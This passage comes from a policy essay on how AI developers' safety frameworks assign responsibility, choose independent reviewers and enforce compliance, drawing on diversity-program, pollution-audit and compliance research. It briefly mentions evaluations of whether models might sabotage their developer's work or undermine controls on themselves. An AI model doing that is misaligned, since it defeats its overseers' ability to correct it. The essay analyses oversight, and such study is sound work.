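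The case for these clauses is reasonable, because one company's restrictions may protect few people if anyone can already get the same dangerous help elsewhere. Stelling and colleagues also cite a warning from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, that fixed thresholds could put careful developers at a disadvantage. But the argument holds only if the competitor's model is available to the same people and at least as useful to them, and a company that wants to release its own model has a motive to conclude that this is true.

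### The case for loose wording

Companies can fairly reply that nobody yet knows how to write good rules for this technology. A test that seems demanding today may be useless in a year, and a company that promised to rely on it would then have to choose between breaking its word and following a bad rule. Stelling and colleagues accept that discretion may be pragmatic.

Their scores partly support this defense. The highest score for information security measures, where companies can borrow established methods, was 74 percent, compared with 40 percent for safeguards against misuse. It would be odd to demand equal precision in both areas.

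But the defense is much weaker for governance. Companies in other industries have had board risk committees and internal auditors for decades. An AI developer doesn't need a breakthrough in testing to specify who makes a decision, when they must make it and what they will publish about it. It can leave the technical judgment open and still commit to recording who made it and why. A company that matched the best of its peers would reach 75 percent in governance, the highest figure in any dimension. The low median therefore looks more like a failure to adopt known practices than a lack of knowledge.

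The law may give companies another reason to be vague. California can fine large developers up to $1 million for violating their own frameworks, so a cautious lawyer would presumably prefer "may" to "will" when drafting one. It remains unclear, however, what counts as a violation.

Even a perfectly precise text is weak evidence of what the company does. Stelling and colleagues note that xAI released Grok 4 without a model card, the usual report on a model's testing, though it had committed to sharing evaluation results. They also found that 16 of the 65 best scores belonged to companies outside the five leading developers. Those companies may have better ideas, or they may make ambitious promises more easily because they face less pressure to keep them.

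A company can also do more than a vague text requires. Constantin reports that OpenAI's new monitoring adds about 20 percent to its computing costs. OpenAI adopted the monitoring before it had published the new framework, but after a damaging breach, which may have influenced the decision more than any clause did.

Northfield, the invented developer, would do well on this check because its ten-day rule is easy to verify, even though its review could not delay the launch.

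## Is one person or office responsible?

Even a precise commitment can fail if no one person or office is responsible for keeping it. Suppose a developer promises in its framework to finish testing before a release. The researchers, the product team and the senior managers may all support the promise, and each may assume that someone else is making sure it is kept.

The sociologist Max Weber argued that executives with a specialized goal must appoint specialists and give them authority to achieve it. *Best Practices or Best Guesses?* (Kalev, Dobbin and Kelly, 2006) combined this advice with Meyer and Rowan's idea of decoupling. Staff often ignore a newly announced goal and carry on with their old routines. They may have too much else to take in, value the old way of working, or see nothing in the new goal for themselves. For example, a university department can advertise every job openly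 while its chair still asks friends to suggest candidates.

Line managers also have production quotas and financial targets. A duty that everyone shares tends to give way to these targets when it is no one's main job. At an AI developer, the competing target is often a launch date. The remedy that follows from Weber is a responsibility structure, meaning a person, office or committee that has to reach the goal and monitor progress towards it.

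### Seven programs in 708 workplaces

Kalev and her colleagues tested this idea on American employers' efforts to bring more women and black people into management. Employers had spent decades adopting diversity programs with little evidence that any of them worked. The study covered seven, in three groups:

- Responsibility structures: affirmative action plans, diversity committees and full-time diversity staff. In an affirmative action plan, an employer reviews its workforce every year and sets goals and timetables for employing women and minorities. Federal rules require contractors to put a member of staff in charge of the plan.
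- Programs to reduce managers' bias: diversity training, and evaluations that judge managers partly on diversity.
- Programs to reduce isolation: networking and mentoring for women and minorities.

Larger private employers must tell the federal government each year how many people of each race and sex they employ in each broad type of job. Kalev and colleagues obtained these reports for 1971 to 2002, then surveyed human resources managers about when each workplace had started and stopped each program. This gave them usable histories for 708 workplaces, with a median of 25 years of data.

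They compared each workplace with itself before and after it adopted a program, so lasting differences in how committed workplaces were to diversity couldn't distort the results. They also controlled for things that changed over time, such as the workplace's size, its other diversity programs, lawsuits against it and the local labor market.

The table shows how a manager's odds of belonging to each group changed after a workplace adopted a program. The odds are the share of managers in the group divided by the share outside it. "No clear change" means the estimate was not statistically significant.

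| Program | White men | White women | Black women | Black men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Affirmative action plan | −8% | +9% | No clear change | +4% |
| Diversity committee | −8% | +19% | +27% | +12% |
| Full-time diversity staff | No clear change | +11% | +13% | +14% |
| Diversity training | No clear change | No clear change | −7% | No clear change |
| Diversity evaluations | No clear change | +6% | No clear change | −8% |
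| Networking | −8% | +8% | No clear change | −9% |
| Mentoring | No clear change | No clear change | +24% | No clear change |

Committees and full-time staff were the only programs followed by gains for all three disadvantaged groups. Training, the most common program after affirmative action plans, was followed by gains for none of them. In 2002, 39 percent of the workplaces had training, but only 19 percent had a committee and 11 percent had full-time staff.

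The gains were small in absolute terms. On average, a committee raised black women's share of management from 1.4 to 1.8 percent, and full-time staff raised black men's share from 2.1 to 2.4 percent. The federal reports also put every job above first-line supervisor into one category, so the study can't show whether anyone reached the executive ranks.

The other four programs did better in workplaces that had a responsibility structure. Training and evaluations had better results for white women there, mentoring had better results for black women, and networking did less harm to black men. The difference was largest for evaluations. After an employer introduced them, the odds that a manager was a white man rose by about a third if nobody was responsible for diversity, but this increase disappeared if somebody was. Each program improved for only one of the three disadvantaged groups, however,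 so a responsibility structure helped these programs but did not make them reliable.

### How a responsible office gets results

An office can change outcomes only by changing what people do. Kalev and colleagues summarize a 1999 study in which Edelman and Petterson found that equal-opportunity departments increased diversity only indirectly, by expanding the programs that recruited women and minorities.

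Kalev and her colleagues also found that recruitment programs raised the odds for the three disadvantaged groups by 10 to 14 percent. But after they accounted for recruitment, full-time staff still made a difference. The studies therefore disagree about whether recruitment explains the whole effect. Either way, a new office that hasn't changed how the rest of the company works probably hasn't achieved much.

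Later work on training suggests another way an appointment could matter. Kalev and Dobbin, in *Does Diversity Training Increase Corporate Diversity?*, studied 805 workplaces over the same period. Voluntary training for managers was followed by gains for four of seven underrepresented groups. Mandatory training, which was four times as common, was followed by losses for black women and Asian-American women and gains for none of the groups. They argue that managers resist a goal that seems to come from outside, particularly from the law, and accept one that seems to be their own or their employer's.

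On this account, appointing a diversity manager helps partly because it shows staff that the chief executive cares. The evidence for this is mixed. In workplaces with neither a federal contract nor a diversity manager, mandatory training was followed by losses for five groups. A diversity manager removed the losses for black men and Asian-American women, but white women, black women and Asian-American men still lost ground. When employers' mandatory training focused on the law, having a diversity manager made little difference.

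In *Retooling Career Systems to Fight Workplace Bias*, Kalev and Dobbin (2024) extended the data to 2015 and found a similar pattern. After training about legal compliance, black women's share of management fell 14 percent and white women's fell 12 percent. After training about working with people from different backgrounds, black men's share rose 10 percent. Three-quarters of the firms that trained their managers still used the legal approach.

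These studies share much of the same data, so their agreement with the 2006 study doesn't independently confirm it. But evidence from a very different field, workplace safety, also suggests that training alone is a weak remedy. Kalev and Dobbin cite a survey of 80 safety training programs, of which only 25 changed behavior and 17 reduced injuries. If an AI developer responds to a missed safety test by sending everyone on a course, it probably won't help much unless somebody also changes how the work gets done.

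If a responsible officer at an AI developer works mainly by monitoring, even an obscure one could be effective as long as they have good information. If the appointment works mainly as a signal, staff have to believe that the company's leaders wanted it, and an officer whom everyone sees as a legal formality may have little influence. The diversity studies can't settle whether monitoring or signaling matters more.

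### How far the evidence carries

Employers chose whether to adopt these programs, so something else might have caused both the program and the change in who held management jobs. For example, a new chief executive might have created a diversity committee and also promoted more women. Kalev and colleagues tested whether the change had already begun two or three years before adoption, and mostly found that it had not. The results also held when they looked only at workplaces that adopted a given program at some point. These are good checks, but they can't rule out that a new executive created the program and began promoting more women at the same time.

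The histories came from people's memories and company records. The typical respondent had been at the workplace for 11 years and had to report on events as far back as 1971. Respondents were asked to consult files and colleagues, and the main results held when the researchers dropped the data from before 1990. But in that check they could no longer compare each workplace with itself over time, which was the main strength of the design.

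The evidence is weaker for affirmative action plans than for committees or staff. When the researchers accounted for the similarity between one year's figures and the next, the plans' effects on white men and women were no longer statistically significant at the usual level. They also cite earlier research on 89 California state agencies, which found that those with affirmative action programs integrated jobs by sex more slowly. Those agencies had started out more integrated, so they may have had less room to improve.

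An employer's motives for adopting a procedure may be a poor guide to whether it works. In Westphal and Zajac's research on executive pay, late adopters were more likely to be seeking legitimacy, but Kalev and her colleagues found that diversity programs worked no better among early adopters than among late ones. Some employers may have set up a committee for appearances and ended up with one that worked, as the agency in Tilcsik's study did with its policy.

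The biggest difficulty in applying this to AI is that a safety officer cannot count the catastrophes they have prevented. Employers could count their managers every year, so a diversity officer could tell a department that it was falling behind and see a year later whether it had caught up. A safety officer at an AI developer can count overdue tests, missing safeguards and unanswered warnings, which may reveal neglect but are a poor guide to how much danger remains.

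Kalev and Dobbin say that even diversity officers rarely know whether their own programs work, because recessions, the supply of workers and other changes inside the firm affect the same numbers. Researchers can partly solve this by comparing hundreds of firms. But only about a dozen AI developers have published safety frameworks, most of them within the past few years, so nobody could repeat the 2006 study on them.

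The argument that a neglected goal needs someone to notice the neglect should also apply to AI developers, because it depends on managers having competing demands on their time, and managers at AI developers have many. The effect sizes don't apply, so they don't show that naming a safety officer makes a framework 10 or 20 percent more effective.

### Who is responsible at AI developers

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer is the clearest example of a named officer. Decisions to develop and deploy models need the officer's approval, which gives the role some real authority, but how much depends largely on what happens when the chief executive disagrees.

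Anthropic has also given its Long-Term Benefit Trust a larger role. Since April 2026 the company has had to brief the trust regularly, and the trust has had the power to approve its choice of outside reviewers. This gives a body outside management a regular chance to ask whether the officer is doing the job. In March the company published an update to its rules on reporting breaches that lets staff inquire informally about a possible violation. This could help people who aren't sure that a rule applies and so may be reluctant to accuse a colleague of breaking it.

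In 2026 Anthropic's policy shifted from fixed safeguards to arguments about risk, which made the officer's job harder to check. Anthropic acknowledges that developers may have very different views of what makes a good risk assessment. An officer enforcing a fixed list can point to a missing safeguard, but one who judges arguments has to defend a judgment, probably to colleagues who want to go ahead. Anthropic also clarified in April that it remains free to pause development whenever it thinks this appropriate, so the officer can always argue for a pause but may have no rule to cite in support.

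Anthropic's public roadmap of safety goals has some of the features of an affirmative action plan. In April 2026 Anthropic reported that it had met two of the goals: launching a set of ambitious research projects and finishing an internal report on how changes to its data retention policies could improve its safeguards. It then replaced the first goal with more detailed ones for the projects. Such goals help outsiders see whether work is moving, but launching projects and finishing a report do not in themselves reduce risk.

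OpenAI gives the central role to a committee, the Safety Advisory Group. In the diversity study, committees did at least as well as full-time staff for white and black women, so choosing a committee is not inherently weak. Kalev and her colleagues suggest that committees may work by getting people from different departments to take responsibility for a shared goal. But those committees typically oversaw programs and monitored progress, whereas OpenAI's group only advises leaders who can overrule it.

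The people responsible for OpenAI's final decision therefore also have to worry about revenue, competitors and launch dates. Weber's argument suggests that they will often put these concerns ahead of safety. But no one else at the company has as much power to delay a launch, and a specialist with a narrower job might find it easier to say no but harder to make anyone listen.

Google DeepMind may still have the three councils that its framework used to name. If it does, naming them again would show outsiders who is responsible and take the company little effort.

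Naming an officer would do little, though, to strengthen commitments as loose as some of xAI's. If a company writes in its framework only that it may take some step, even a conscientious officer can't insist on it.

### Responsibility without authority

*Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (Ali, Christin and colleagues, 2023) describes what can happen to people who have a safety-related job without the power to do it. It draws on 25 interviews, mostly with people who had worked on responsible AI at technology companies. Four were with people who worked on machine learning more generally, to include the perspective of those outside responsible AI.

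Most product teams were friendly. Colleagues told the ethics workers they wanted to help, and few objected to fairness in principle. Problems arose when a recommendation threatened a launch. Product managers controlled the time and money, and a team that had already trained its model had little room to change it. Ethics workers could ask for a new dataset or more testing, but they usually couldn't require either.

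The companies also judged staff on numbers such as revenue and monthly users. An intern at one company had to show that slowing a product down would save more money than it cost, and never saw anyone find such evidence. When ethics workers offered engineers tools for measuring fairness, the engineers asked what score they had to reach, and often nobody could say. AI safety staff may well face the same question, since most frameworks contain almost no numerical thresholds.

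Frequent reorganizations made things worse. The same intern had three bosses in three months. Ethics workers depended on personal relationships because they lacked formal power, so a reorganization could undo months of work. Some avoided words like "ethics" and told product teams they were there to help improve the product.

Much of the risk fell on individuals. One man who had started the ethics work at his company left because he expected to be the one to find a serious problem just before a launch. He would then have had to act as a whistleblower, with no protection and in a job too junior for the decision. Ali and colleagues found that such pressure could be especially damaging for people from marginalized backgrounds, who often felt most obliged to speak up.

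The head of safety at Northfield, the invented developer, is in the same position. If the model caused harm, her signature would be on the file, although she had no say over the release date. Naming someone like her can make a company look more accountable while making it easier to blame the wrong person.

A few of the people interviewed described a better arrangement, in which their companies required an assessment at the start of product development and a committee had to review and approve any product the assessment marked as sensitive. Ethics workers generally liked this because the difficult questions came up as part of the process, and they didn't have to raise them alone.

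The study is small and not based on a random sample. Ali and her colleagues approached more than 150 people, and many declined because of confidentiality agreements or legal advice. It is hard to know which way the results are biased, because people with grievances may have been more willing to talk and those with the most to lose may have stayed silent. The companies had about 6,000 or more employees, and most of the work concerned fairness in ordinary products. A developer that has built its reputation on safety may treat its specialists better. The study is still useful because it shows how people can hold a responsible job and have supportive colleagues, yet be unable to change a launch.

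### What to ask about a named officer

An assessor who finds a responsible officer or committee in a framework should ask:

1. Is this the person's main job? The diversity study measured full-time staff. An executive who is also in charge of research or products will face the competing demands that the post is supposed to guard against.
2. What can the officer decide alone? A power to withhold approval is worth much more than a duty to give advice, provided that the release really waits for the approval.
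3. Who can overrule the officer, and who finds out? An officer has more influence if the chief executive must explain a refusal to the board in writing.
4. When does the officer get involved? Ali and colleagues found that early advice could shape a product, while late advice mostly caused a scramble.
5. What does the officer monitor between releases? There should be a regular count of something, even if it is only overdue tests and open recommendations.
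6. What have other teams done differently because of the officer? Edelman and Petterson's result suggests looking for changes in testing, hiring or engineering outside the safety office.
7. Do the product teams know who the officer is? Ali and her colleagues asked ten product managers at large technology companies about their responsible AI teams. Six replied, and only one had heard of such a team.
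8. What happens to the officer after an unpopular decision? Staff who report a suspected breach at Anthropic can stay anonymous, but an officer who holds up a launch can't.

A company could answer several of these questions by recording each time the officer objected to a plan, who made the final decision, and what changed as a result. It could show the record to its board or an outside reviewer without publishing it. An empty record would need explaining, since the models may have given the officer no reason to object, or the officer may have learned not to.

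## Is the reviewer independent of the people reviewed?

A safety officer who objects to a launch is still an employee, and the executives who want the launch may set the officer's pay and budget. One remedy is to bring in reviewers from outside. But outsiders can depend on a company too, so an assessor should ask four separate questions about any reviewer:

1. Who chooses the reviewer?
2. Who pays?
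3. Who controls what the reviewer sees?
4. Who decides what the reviewer can publish?

Reviewers are often independent in one respect but not another. A nonprofit that takes no money from a developer may still see only the files the developer selects, while an accounting firm that can open every file may fear losing a big client.

### Pollution audits in Gujarat

The best evidence that these arrangements matter comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, plants there that could pollute heavily have had to submit an audit every year. Each plant chooses and pays its own auditors, who visit three times, measure what the plant releases into the water and air, and report to both the plant and the state regulator.

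The pollution audit system studied in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) had many safeguards on paper. Auditors needed technical degrees and a new certificate every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could disqualify anyone who filed false reports. Yet when asked about the audits, regulators, auditors and plants all agreed that the results were unreliable. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees on average for an audit, but a full audit of a textile plant, the most common type in the study, cost around 40,000, so some auditors were presumably not taking all the readings.

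Duflo and her colleagues worked with the regulator to test a different system. They took 473 plants around Gujarat's two largest cities and randomly put about half of them under new rules for two years, while the rest kept the old ones. The new rules made four changes:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept the choice.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
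- Engineering colleges repeated a random 20 percent of the readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks. The study calls these repeat visits backchecks.
- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The half of the auditors whose readings came closest to the backchecks got 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter got 40,000, and the least accurate quarter got 35,000. The average stayed at 45,000.

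Under the old system, 29 percent of audits falsely showed a plant's pollution to be within the legal limit. The new rules cut this share by 23 percentage points, to about 6 percent.

Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, including 15 of the 34 firms in the second year. These firms reported more honestly when the plant neither chose nor paid them, so the improvement didn't come from replacing bad auditors with good ones.

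The plants under the new rules also became cleaner. About six months after the last audit, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than at the other plants, a modest drop. Most of the drop came from the dirtiest plants, which had the most to fear from an honest report because the regulator kept its harshest penalties, such as cutting off electricity, for plants far above the limit. More truthful audits would probably have achieved much less if nobody with the power to penalize plants had been reading them.

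Every plant in the treatment group got the whole package, so the experiment can't show how much each change contributed. Duflo and colleagues have some weaker, nonexperimental evidence that paying for accuracy helped in its own right. They also argue that each part depended on the others. Without backchecks, a plant could secretly pay its auditor to lie, and without random assignment, auditors would still gain from a reputation for leniency. Random assignment would achieve little if the fee didn't cover the cost of the work. Their cost estimates support this argument. Doing the job properly cost an auditor about 26,000 rupees more than the usual practice, but the new fee was only 21,000 rupees higher than the old one, so on average higher pay alone would not have made honesty more profitable.

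The experiment changed who chose the auditor and who paid, and it added a check on the results. It didn't change what auditors could see or who received their reports. Plants still knew when the auditors were coming, for example, and could have run their pollution controls harder that day. The study therefore provides strong evidence on who chooses and pays a reviewer, but little on access or publication.

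Backchecks also work best where two people can take the same measurement with the same equipment. There is no agreed way to measure whether an AI model would deceive its developer, but a second team could repeat a sample of an evaluator's tests on the same saved copy of the model. Large differences between the two sets of results would be informative. Randomly assigning evaluators would be harder because few organizations can do the work, but someone other than the developer could still choose among them.

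### Reviewers inside the company

The developer chooses and pays its internal reviewers, so they can't be independent in that respect. Their rank matters more, and so does whether they can reach the board without going through the managers they review.

Ellul and Yerramilli (2013), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, built an index of the strength and independence of risk management at large American bank holding companies, the parent companies of banks. The index took into account whether a company had a chief risk officer, whether that person was a senior executive and among the five best paid, and how their pay compared with the chief executive's. It also included how often the board's risk committee met and whether the committee's independent directors had banking experience.

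Banks that scored higher before the 2008 financial crisis had fewer bad loans during it, and their profits and share returns held up better. They also had lower tail risk, meaning their shares fell less on their worst trading days. From 1995 to 2010, a higher score in one year went with lower tail risk and higher profitability in the next.

But the banks chose their own risk managers, and a cautious bank might both promote its risk officer and make safer loans. The study is therefore weaker causal evidence than the Gujarat experiment, though its focus on rare, large losses is closer to the problem AI developers face. It also treats high pay from the company as a source of strength, whereas payment by the plant was part of the problem in Gujarat. The two results are compatible because an insider needs enough standing to win arguments with other executives, while an outsider needs to be able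 to withstand losing the client. An assessor could ask whether a developer's safety officer ranks with its head of product, and whether the chief executive can dismiss the officer without the board's consent.

In *Frontier AI Developers Need an Internal Audit Function*, the governance researcher Jonas Schuett proposes an internal audit team that would be independent of senior management and report directly to the board on whether the company's risk controls work. Most of the frameworks that Stelling and colleagues scored do not provide for anything similar.

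Anthropic's Alignment Stress-Testing Team reviewed a 2025 report on the risk that the company's models might sabotage its work. METR (2025) received an unredacted draft of the team's review when it did its own review of the report. Managers will find it harder to suppress an internal criticism if an outsider has already read it.

Board committees have a different weakness, since directors usually learn about a company from its management. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, part of the OpenAI Foundation's board, will soon also hear from Transluce, a nonprofit research lab that has agreed to assess some of OpenAI's safety testing. According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, the committee will receive the complete findings, including anything OpenAI removes from the public version. Transluce can also take disputes about access or redactions directly to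 the committee. The committee would be in an even stronger position if it chose the assessors itself.

### Outside reviews of risk reports

METR, which has reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports, does well on financial independence. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic laisse six experts examiner Claude de l'intérieur, mais impose des limites*, it takes no funding from Anthropic or other AI companies and relies on donors and public institutions. In August 2026, METR announced that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months, so it shouldn't need a developer's fees.

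METR still needs access, which only the developers can give. An evaluator that expects to lose access after a harsh report has a reason to be lenient, even if the developer isn't paying it. The Gujarat auditors had a similar interest in a reputation for leniency. There is no evidence that METR has softened a finding for this reason.

Anthropic has given METR a lot of nonpublic information. For the 2025 report, METR interviewed key employees and saw internal documents. For a review of how far Anthropic's models might automate AI research, it read five passages that Anthropic had cut from the public text and got answers to more than two dozen questions, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026). When it reviewed a report on Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) read the unredacted version and assessed whether the redactions were justified. This check is useful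 because readers of a redacted report can't tell whether the company removed trade secrets or embarrassing information.

METR's reviews come after Anthropic has made its decision, as Anthropic's policy allows. METR published its review of a section of Anthropic's February 2026 report in May, and its reviews of two sections of the August report in October and November. The reviews can still affect later decisions and may affect the reports. In May, METR (2026) issued an updated review alongside the original to cover changes it expected Anthropic to make to the public text.

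### Embedded evaluators

An embedded evaluator works inside a developer's offices and can see much of what its staff see. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to bring in such evaluators and let them publish their main findings freely. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to match this with "employee-level" access.

The negotiations were harder than the promises suggested. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reports, citing two people familiar with the talks, that as late as October 5 Anthropic and OpenAI wanted strict control over what evaluators could publish. The companies feared that evaluators would take trade secrets to competitors. One idea under discussion was to have the developer's employees watch the evaluators work. Anthropic said this didn't accurately describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI denied seeking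 approval rights over the full text of reports.

Anthropic announced its agreement with METR on October 15. Six METR employees now have company computers, desks and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessment teams. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that customer data, legally privileged information and the design of the models remain off limits. Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes, but it can require redactions in narrow categories agreed in advance. METR can say publicly whether it thinks those redactions were justified.

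Anthropic has three tiers of access for evaluators, and so far only METR is in the top one. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit in the bottom tier, needs Anthropic's approval to publish. Anthropic also plans to use Faculty, which belongs to the consulting firm Accenture. Anthropic says that evaluators must be financially independent of the company they assess, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). But Tom's Hardware reports that Anthropic and Accenture have each committed at least $1 billion to developing new safeguards together. Faculty may do excellent technical work, but Accenture's partnership with Anthropic is so large that Faculty is a poor choice for an independent evaluator.

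OpenAI announced agreements with four organizations on November 16. Transluce's terms are the most fully public. Its staff will spend six weeks on site from early December, and Transluce says their access is not comparable to an employee's. The table compares Transluce's position with those of METR and the auditors in Gujarat.

| | Gujarat, old rules | Gujarat, new rules | METR at Anthropic | Transluce at OpenAI |
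|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the reviewer? | The plant | Researchers, at random | Anthropic | OpenAI, which also approves each person |
| Who pays? | The plant | A central fund | METR's donors | No fee; OpenAI covers computing and equipment |
| Who controls access? | The plant knows the date of each visit | The same | Anthropic, which excludes a few set categories | OpenAI, which decides on each further request |
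| Who decides what to publish? | The auditor must report to the plant and the regulator | The same | METR, subject to narrow redactions | Transluce, subject to redactions; nothing on internal-only models |

The restriction on internal-only models matters because a developer's most capable system may be unreleased. The committee of OpenAI's board will see the results for those models, but the public won't.

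OpenAI's other agreements vary. Apollo Research, which studies whether models deceive their developers, will have six people at OpenAI for four months. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), they will look for models trying to undermine the controls on themselves or their successors. METR will examine OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns from rewards for its behavior. OpenAI acknowledged that this is narrower than what METR had proposed, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). Goodfire, which analyzes the inner workings of models, will mainly serve OpenAI's own researchers, so its role is closer to a contractor's than an auditor's.

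Apollo can talk only to employees OpenAI has approved, though it can suggest others. If someone else approaches Apollo's team, the team must tell OpenAI before any substantive conversation. None of the assessors can read Slack, where much of the company's internal discussion takes place, according to a researcher quoted in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI told NPR that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors.

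Apollo also can't publish what it learns from talking to staff unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. There is a fair reason for this, since an employee may be wrong, but it will tend to exclude problems that staff know about and nobody has written down.

These arrangements still have some value, although some critics call them worthless. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that OpenAI has agreed not to withhold information from Apollo merely because it is unfavorable. Transluce will publish a list of what it asked for and what OpenAI refused, so readers will at least know if OpenAI turns down an important request. Readers usually learn less than that about an audit.

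OpenAI has nonetheless so far fallen short of Altman's promise. Anthropic has come much closer to Amodei's, but only with one evaluator that it selected itself. Anthropic compares its system to bank supervision, in which regulators place examiners inside the largest banks. It concedes the parallel is imperfect, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*. The biggest difference is that a bank can't choose its examiners or ask them to leave.

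### Reviewing whether a company follows its framework

Most of this work examines models and the tests for them. The blogger thezvi points out in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that none of OpenAI's four assessments covers whether the company keeps its own safety commitments. A reviewer could find every test sound and never learn that managers had skipped a required approval.

Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks*, argue for checking compliance directly, through reviews like the one Anthropic commissions about once a year. They expect such reviews to improve compliance, partly because people work more carefully when they expect an audit and employees sometimes tell a reviewer what they haven't told their bosses. The results would also reassure competitors, which is useful because several frameworks let a company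 relax its safeguards if a rival has done so. They reason from other industries, since nobody has tested such reviews across AI developers.

Homewood and colleagues are frank about the costs:

- Security. Reviewers may see how a company protects its models, and a leak could help a thief. One study they cite counted 247 security incidents that third parties had caused at public companies between 2000 and 2020.
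- Expense. Fees are only part of it, because managers, lawyers and engineers all have to spend time on the review. Smaller developers may not be able to afford one.
- A shortage of qualified reviewers. The big accounting firms know how to check compliance but know little about frontier AI. Organizations like METR and Apollo know the models well, but in 2025 they had limited staff and had never done a compliance review.
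- False assurance. A reviewer who wants to keep a large client may pass a company that should fail, and the risk is greater for a small reviewer with few other clients.

A company can ease the shortage by pairing an accounting firm with an evaluation organization, but this makes contracts more complicated and responsibility for the result less clear. False assurance is harder to address. Homewood and colleagues suggest avoiding reviewers who sell the company other services, which would count against Faculty. The Gujarat experiment suggests a stronger safeguard, in which developers would pay into a common fund and an outside body would assign the reviewers and have a second team repeat some of their work.

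Some protections against leaks can also weaken a review. Homewood and colleagues suggest escorting reviewers around the building and tracking which files they open. These are sensible precautions against theft, but employees may be less candid if the company knows whom the reviewer has met. OpenAI's employees may have particular reason to worry, because the company recently fired three safety researchers, ostensibly for sharing information inappropriately during an outside collaboration on safety. All three have criticized the new terms for assessors. Private interviews, which Homewood and colleagues recommend and METR has requested, would help employees speak candidly.

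The design of the review matters as much as the choice of reviewer. Homewood and colleagues describe three levels of review. In the least ambitious, an accounting firm reads documents such as policies and organization charts, and the company announces that a review took place but doesn't delay anything because of the findings. In the most ambitious, reviewers also interview staff and inspect technical systems every year, and the company holds off on certain actions until it complies in key areas.

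## Does the procedure have resources and consequences?

An independent reviewer may find that a company never paid for the work its procedure requires, or that nothing happens to people who skip that work. Corporate compliance programs, which use training, hotlines and codes of conduct to prevent lawbreaking, often have these problems. Companies have used such programs for decades, so there is more evidence about them than about safety frameworks.

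### Why compliance programs fail

In *Cosmetic Compliance and the Failure of Negotiated Governance*, Krawiec (2003) argued that American law encourages compliance programs that look good without working. Under federal sentencing guidelines adopted in 1991, a convicted company could cut its fine by up to 60 percent if it had an "effective" compliance program. Other regulators followed with similar rules. But a company can easily copy the outward signs of such a program, and a court will struggle to tell years later whether it worked. A company that profits from breaking the law can therefore set up a hotline, keep breaking the law, and pay a smaller fine if it is caught. Honest companies have to buy the same program, because the law treats companies without one harshly.

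Only two companies received the discount between 1994 and 2001, yet 53 percent of the ethics officers in one survey said the guidelines had strongly influenced their company's commitment to ethics.

Krawiec found little evidence that the programs deterred anyone. In one study, 57 employees interviewed at four large Canadian companies couldn't give specific examples of the ethics code changing what they did. Only three large studies had tested the kind of program the guidelines recommend, and none found that it reduced lawbreaking. One of them found more willful and repeated workplace safety violations at companies with these programs. The researchers suspected the programs were for show, though companies with bad records may buy bigger programs. The only part of the recommended program this study left out was putting a specific person in charge, which is a serious gap because responsibility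 structures did well in the diversity research.

*Why Compliance Programs Fail* (Chen and Soltes, 2018) blames these failures on poor measurement. Chen advised federal prosecutors on compliance programs from 2015 to 2017. Companies under investigation brought her large binders of policies, but no evidence that they had tested the policies or counted the breaches.

One example is Garth Peterson, a Morgan Stanley employee whom prosecutors charged in 2012. The bank had given him seven training sessions and 35 reminders about the kind of bribery he later committed. Peterson said afterward that employees could join a training call, give their name, and put the phone aside to do other work. The Justice Department chose not to prosecute the bank, and observers took this as approval of its compliance program.

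Companies commonly judge training by how many employees finish it, which shows neither what they learned nor whether they behave differently. The number of people disciplined can also mislead. A company that punishes five people may have caught everyone who broke the rules, or it may have left another 45 unpunished. In a survey that Chen and Soltes cite, 70 percent of companies tried to measure whether their programs worked, but only a third of those were confident that they were using the right measures.

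The article is based on professional experience, not a controlled study. The statistical models it recommends would need far more data than an AI developer with a few releases a year could supply. But a developer can still follow its basic advice to decide what each part of a program is for and measure that.

### A bad measure and a better one

Suppose Northfield, an invented developer, releases twelve models in a year. Its safety team reports that it finished all twelve reviews on time and that the head of safety replied to each one in writing, so the board sees a score of 100 percent. The score would be the same if the reviewers had found nothing, or if they had found something terrible and the launch committee had never heard about it.

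The review is meant to get problems fixed before release, so a better measure would start with the number of problems the reviewers raised. Suppose they asked for more testing or stronger safeguards before eight of the twelve releases, and Northfield did the work in time for two. The board would see two out of eight and could ask about the other six.

This measure also has a weakness, because managers could improve the score by pressing reviewers to ask for less. Northfield could guard against this with a drill, much as some companies have testers call their own hotlines. Once or twice a year, someone outside the product team would give the reviewers a model with a serious fault that only a few people knew about. Northfield would then record whether the reviewers found the fault, whether their report reached the launch committee, and whether the committee moved the date. The drill would waste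 some people's time, and the organizers would have to end it before customers were affected, but it would be one of the few ways to observe directly whether a bad result can stop a release.

### A code without sanctions

The chemical industry is the best-studied example of companies promising to regulate themselves. Public opinion turned against the whole industry in the 1980s, after a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The industry's American trade association responded in 1989 with the Responsible Care program. Every member had to adopt ten principles and six codes, which together contained more than 100 management practices.

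The codes required companies to have environmental programs but did not specify how much pollution they had to cut. Each company set its own targets and graded its own progress, and its chief executive signed the result. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a persistent offender but had never done so.

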